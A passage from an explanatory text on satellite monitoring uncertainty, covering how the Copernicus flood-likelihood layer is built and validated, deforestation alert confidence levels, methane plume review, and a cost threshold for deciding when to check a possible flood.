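A farmer or an inspector can't determine whether a given plot lost forest from the fact that 6.85% of the region did. Even a district may be too small for a precise estimate. With ten reference points and a true loss of 7%, an estimate from the labels alone has a standard error of eight percentage points. Decisions about a single plot still depend on the model's score for that plot, which operating services provide.

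### Copernicus flood monitoring

The Global Flood Monitoring service of the EU's Copernicus programme automatically maps floods in every new Sentinel-1 radar image of land. Three independent algorithms process each image, and a pixel counts as flooded if at least two of them classify it as flooded. The service also gives each pixel outside the excluded areas a flood likelihood from 0 to 100.

Krullikowski, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product*, explain how the service computes its flood likelihood. It takes the plain average of the results from three algorithms, with some later adjustments. The first algorithm averages scores for the radar brightness, the slope and the size of the water patch. The second takes the lower of two probabilities: that the pixel is water and that it has changed. The third compares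 the pixel's new brightness with its history.

Because the three numbers measure different things, their average isn't strictly a probability, and a value of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of such pixels are flooded. The Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance's *Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Product User Manual* (2025) calls the layer a simplified "appraisal of trust". Its overview table defines the value as the likelihood of a correct flood classification, which could suggest that a 5 marks an unreliable label. But according to the manual's detailed description, a 5 means the pixel is classified as dry with high confidence, and the least certain values are around 50.

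If the algorithms find a flood where the service considers radar mapping unreliable, the software changes the label to "no flood" and sets the likelihood to a fixed 49. The excluded areas include many cities, dense forests, steep slopes and smooth surfaces that resemble water. These places look dry in the flood layer, so users also need to load the exclusion mask and treat the masked pixels as not assessed.

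Two separate advisory flags warn of temporary conditions. One marks areas where dry soil, frost or snow may look like water, and the other areas where wind may have roughened real water. The software leaves the flood map unchanged in flagged areas, so the user has to decide how far to trust it there.

Krullikowski and colleagues checked the likelihoods for one flood in Myanmar against a Sentinel-2 flood map, with the two observations about a day apart. More than 80% of the pixels had values near 0 or 100, and these agreed fairly well with the reference map. Pixels with mid-range values were flooded more often than their likelihood implied, mostly along flood edges and river channels. One flood is weak evidence for a global service, and the water may have moved in a day. But underestimates are the more dangerous error for rescue work because they make flooded places look safer than they are.

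The service tests its flood outlines much more often. It uses the critical success index (the intersection over union of the flood class), and the contract requires at least 70%. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports values of 72.7 to 89.1% for ten of the twelve floods in its 2025 assessment. The other two were below the requirement, with 63.4% for coastal Ecuador and 67.0% for central Ireland.

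Maps with very different errors can score 70%. One could miss 30% of the flood with no false alarms, while another could find the whole flood but overstate its area by 43%. The assessors also selected the twelve cases, so the range doesn't estimate the accuracy of a typical flood map. The assessment's summary mentions no test of the likelihood values.

Users who find a mistake can report it by email or through a web form. The support desk is open during office hours five days a week, while the target for delivering maps is within eight hours. A correction is therefore unlikely to arrive in time for the first response, though it may help improve later versions. In April 2025 the operators released a new version, and JRC found it significantly more accurate than the old one on two of the three floods used to compare them.

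### Deforestation alerts and methane plumes

Deforestation alert services usually report a confidence level instead of a percentage. On Global Forest Watch, a public platform that combines alerts from optical and radar satellites, a first detection has low confidence. The level rises when later images confirm the change and is highest when more than one alert system detects it. Unconfirmed alerts eventually disappear.

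Such a level is a count of pieces of evidence, and it can be read as a probability only after someone has checked a random sample of alerts at each level. Two detections are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. If each of two images has a 10% chance of a false detection and the errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But a drought that strips the leaves from a dry forest could cause false detections in both images. Agreement between radar and optical systems is better evidence because they respond to different properties of the forest.

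A ranger who waits for higher-confidence alerts makes fewer wasted trips but arrives after more trees have fallen. Adding up alerts does not give a reliable annual total of forest clearing, because the sum leaves out missed clearings. Estimating that total requires a reference sample that includes forest without any alerts.

In methane monitoring, people make the final decision. In the United Nations Environment Programme's alert system, software searches satellite images for plumes, and analysts inspect the candidates before the programme notifies governments and companies. Review is practical because large plumes are rare compared with flooded pixels, and it is worthwhile because a false accusation would be harmful.

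The published estimate for a methane leak is typically an emission rate with an error range. The range covers uncertainty about the size of the leak, but not about whether the plume is real. Much of it comes from uncertainty about wind speed, because the same visible plume implies twice the emission rate if the wind is twice as fast. Researchers test these estimates by releasing known amounts of methane during a satellite overpass without telling the analysts how much. These tests mostly take place in open, flat terrain, so they may be a poor guide to accuracy at offshore platforms or in mountains.

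Human review reduces false alarms but can't recover plumes the software missed. If the software finds 80 of 100 real plumes and analysts accept 90% of those, the system reports 72. To estimate how many plumes the system missed, analysts would have to examine a random sample of the images the software rejected and re-examine some of their own rejections.

### When to check a possible flood

An agency with a usable probability still has to choose when to act. Suppose checking a place costs 1 unit and missing a flood there costs 10. Without a check, the expected loss is 10 times the flood probability p. Checking is cheaper when

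$$10\,p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1$$

A place is worth checking when its probability of flooding exceeds a threshold, which is the cost of a check divided by the loss the check would prevent if the place were flooded. A map that shows only the more probable class uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if a missed flood costs twice as much as a check. If a missed flood costs 10 times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.1. It rises to 0.125 if crews find only 80% of the floods they look for, because checking a flooded place then prevents an average loss of 8 times the cost of the check.

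Now suppose the model reports 0.02 for 1,000 places where the true frequency is 0.2. The agency checks none of them and expects to miss 20 floods, at a cost of 200. It misses 200 floods, at a cost of 2,000, when checking every place would have cost 1,000. The opposite error costs less here. If the model reports 0.2 where the true frequency is 0.02, the agency spends 1,000 on checks to avoid a loss of 200.

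Calibration matters most near the threshold at which the agency checks a place. A model that reports a flood probability of 0.5 where the true probability is 0.9 is badly calibrated, but the agency checks the place either way because both values are above the threshold. An average such as the expected calibration error doesn't show whether errors cross the threshold, so a team should measure how often floods occur among cases that score below it. For the Copernicus likelihoods, the team should use past local floods to measure how often places in each range of values flooded, because a likelihood of 10 may not correspond to a probability of 0.1.

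When more places exceed the threshold than crews can check, the agency should rank them by the loss that a check would prevent. A farm with a flood probability of 0.6 and a possible loss of 10 has an expected loss of 6. A village with a probability of 0.15 and a possible loss of 200 has an expected loss of 30, so it comes first even though it is probably dry.

The agency can guard against an overconfident model by also checking a random sample of places that the model rates as safe. If it visits 100 places with a score of 0.02, it should find about two floods. Finding 20 would show that the true frequency is nearer 0.2 and that all such places need checking. The visits cost 100 units, compared with the 2,000 lost in the example. The agency should spread them over several valleys and floods, because neighbouring places tend to flood together.
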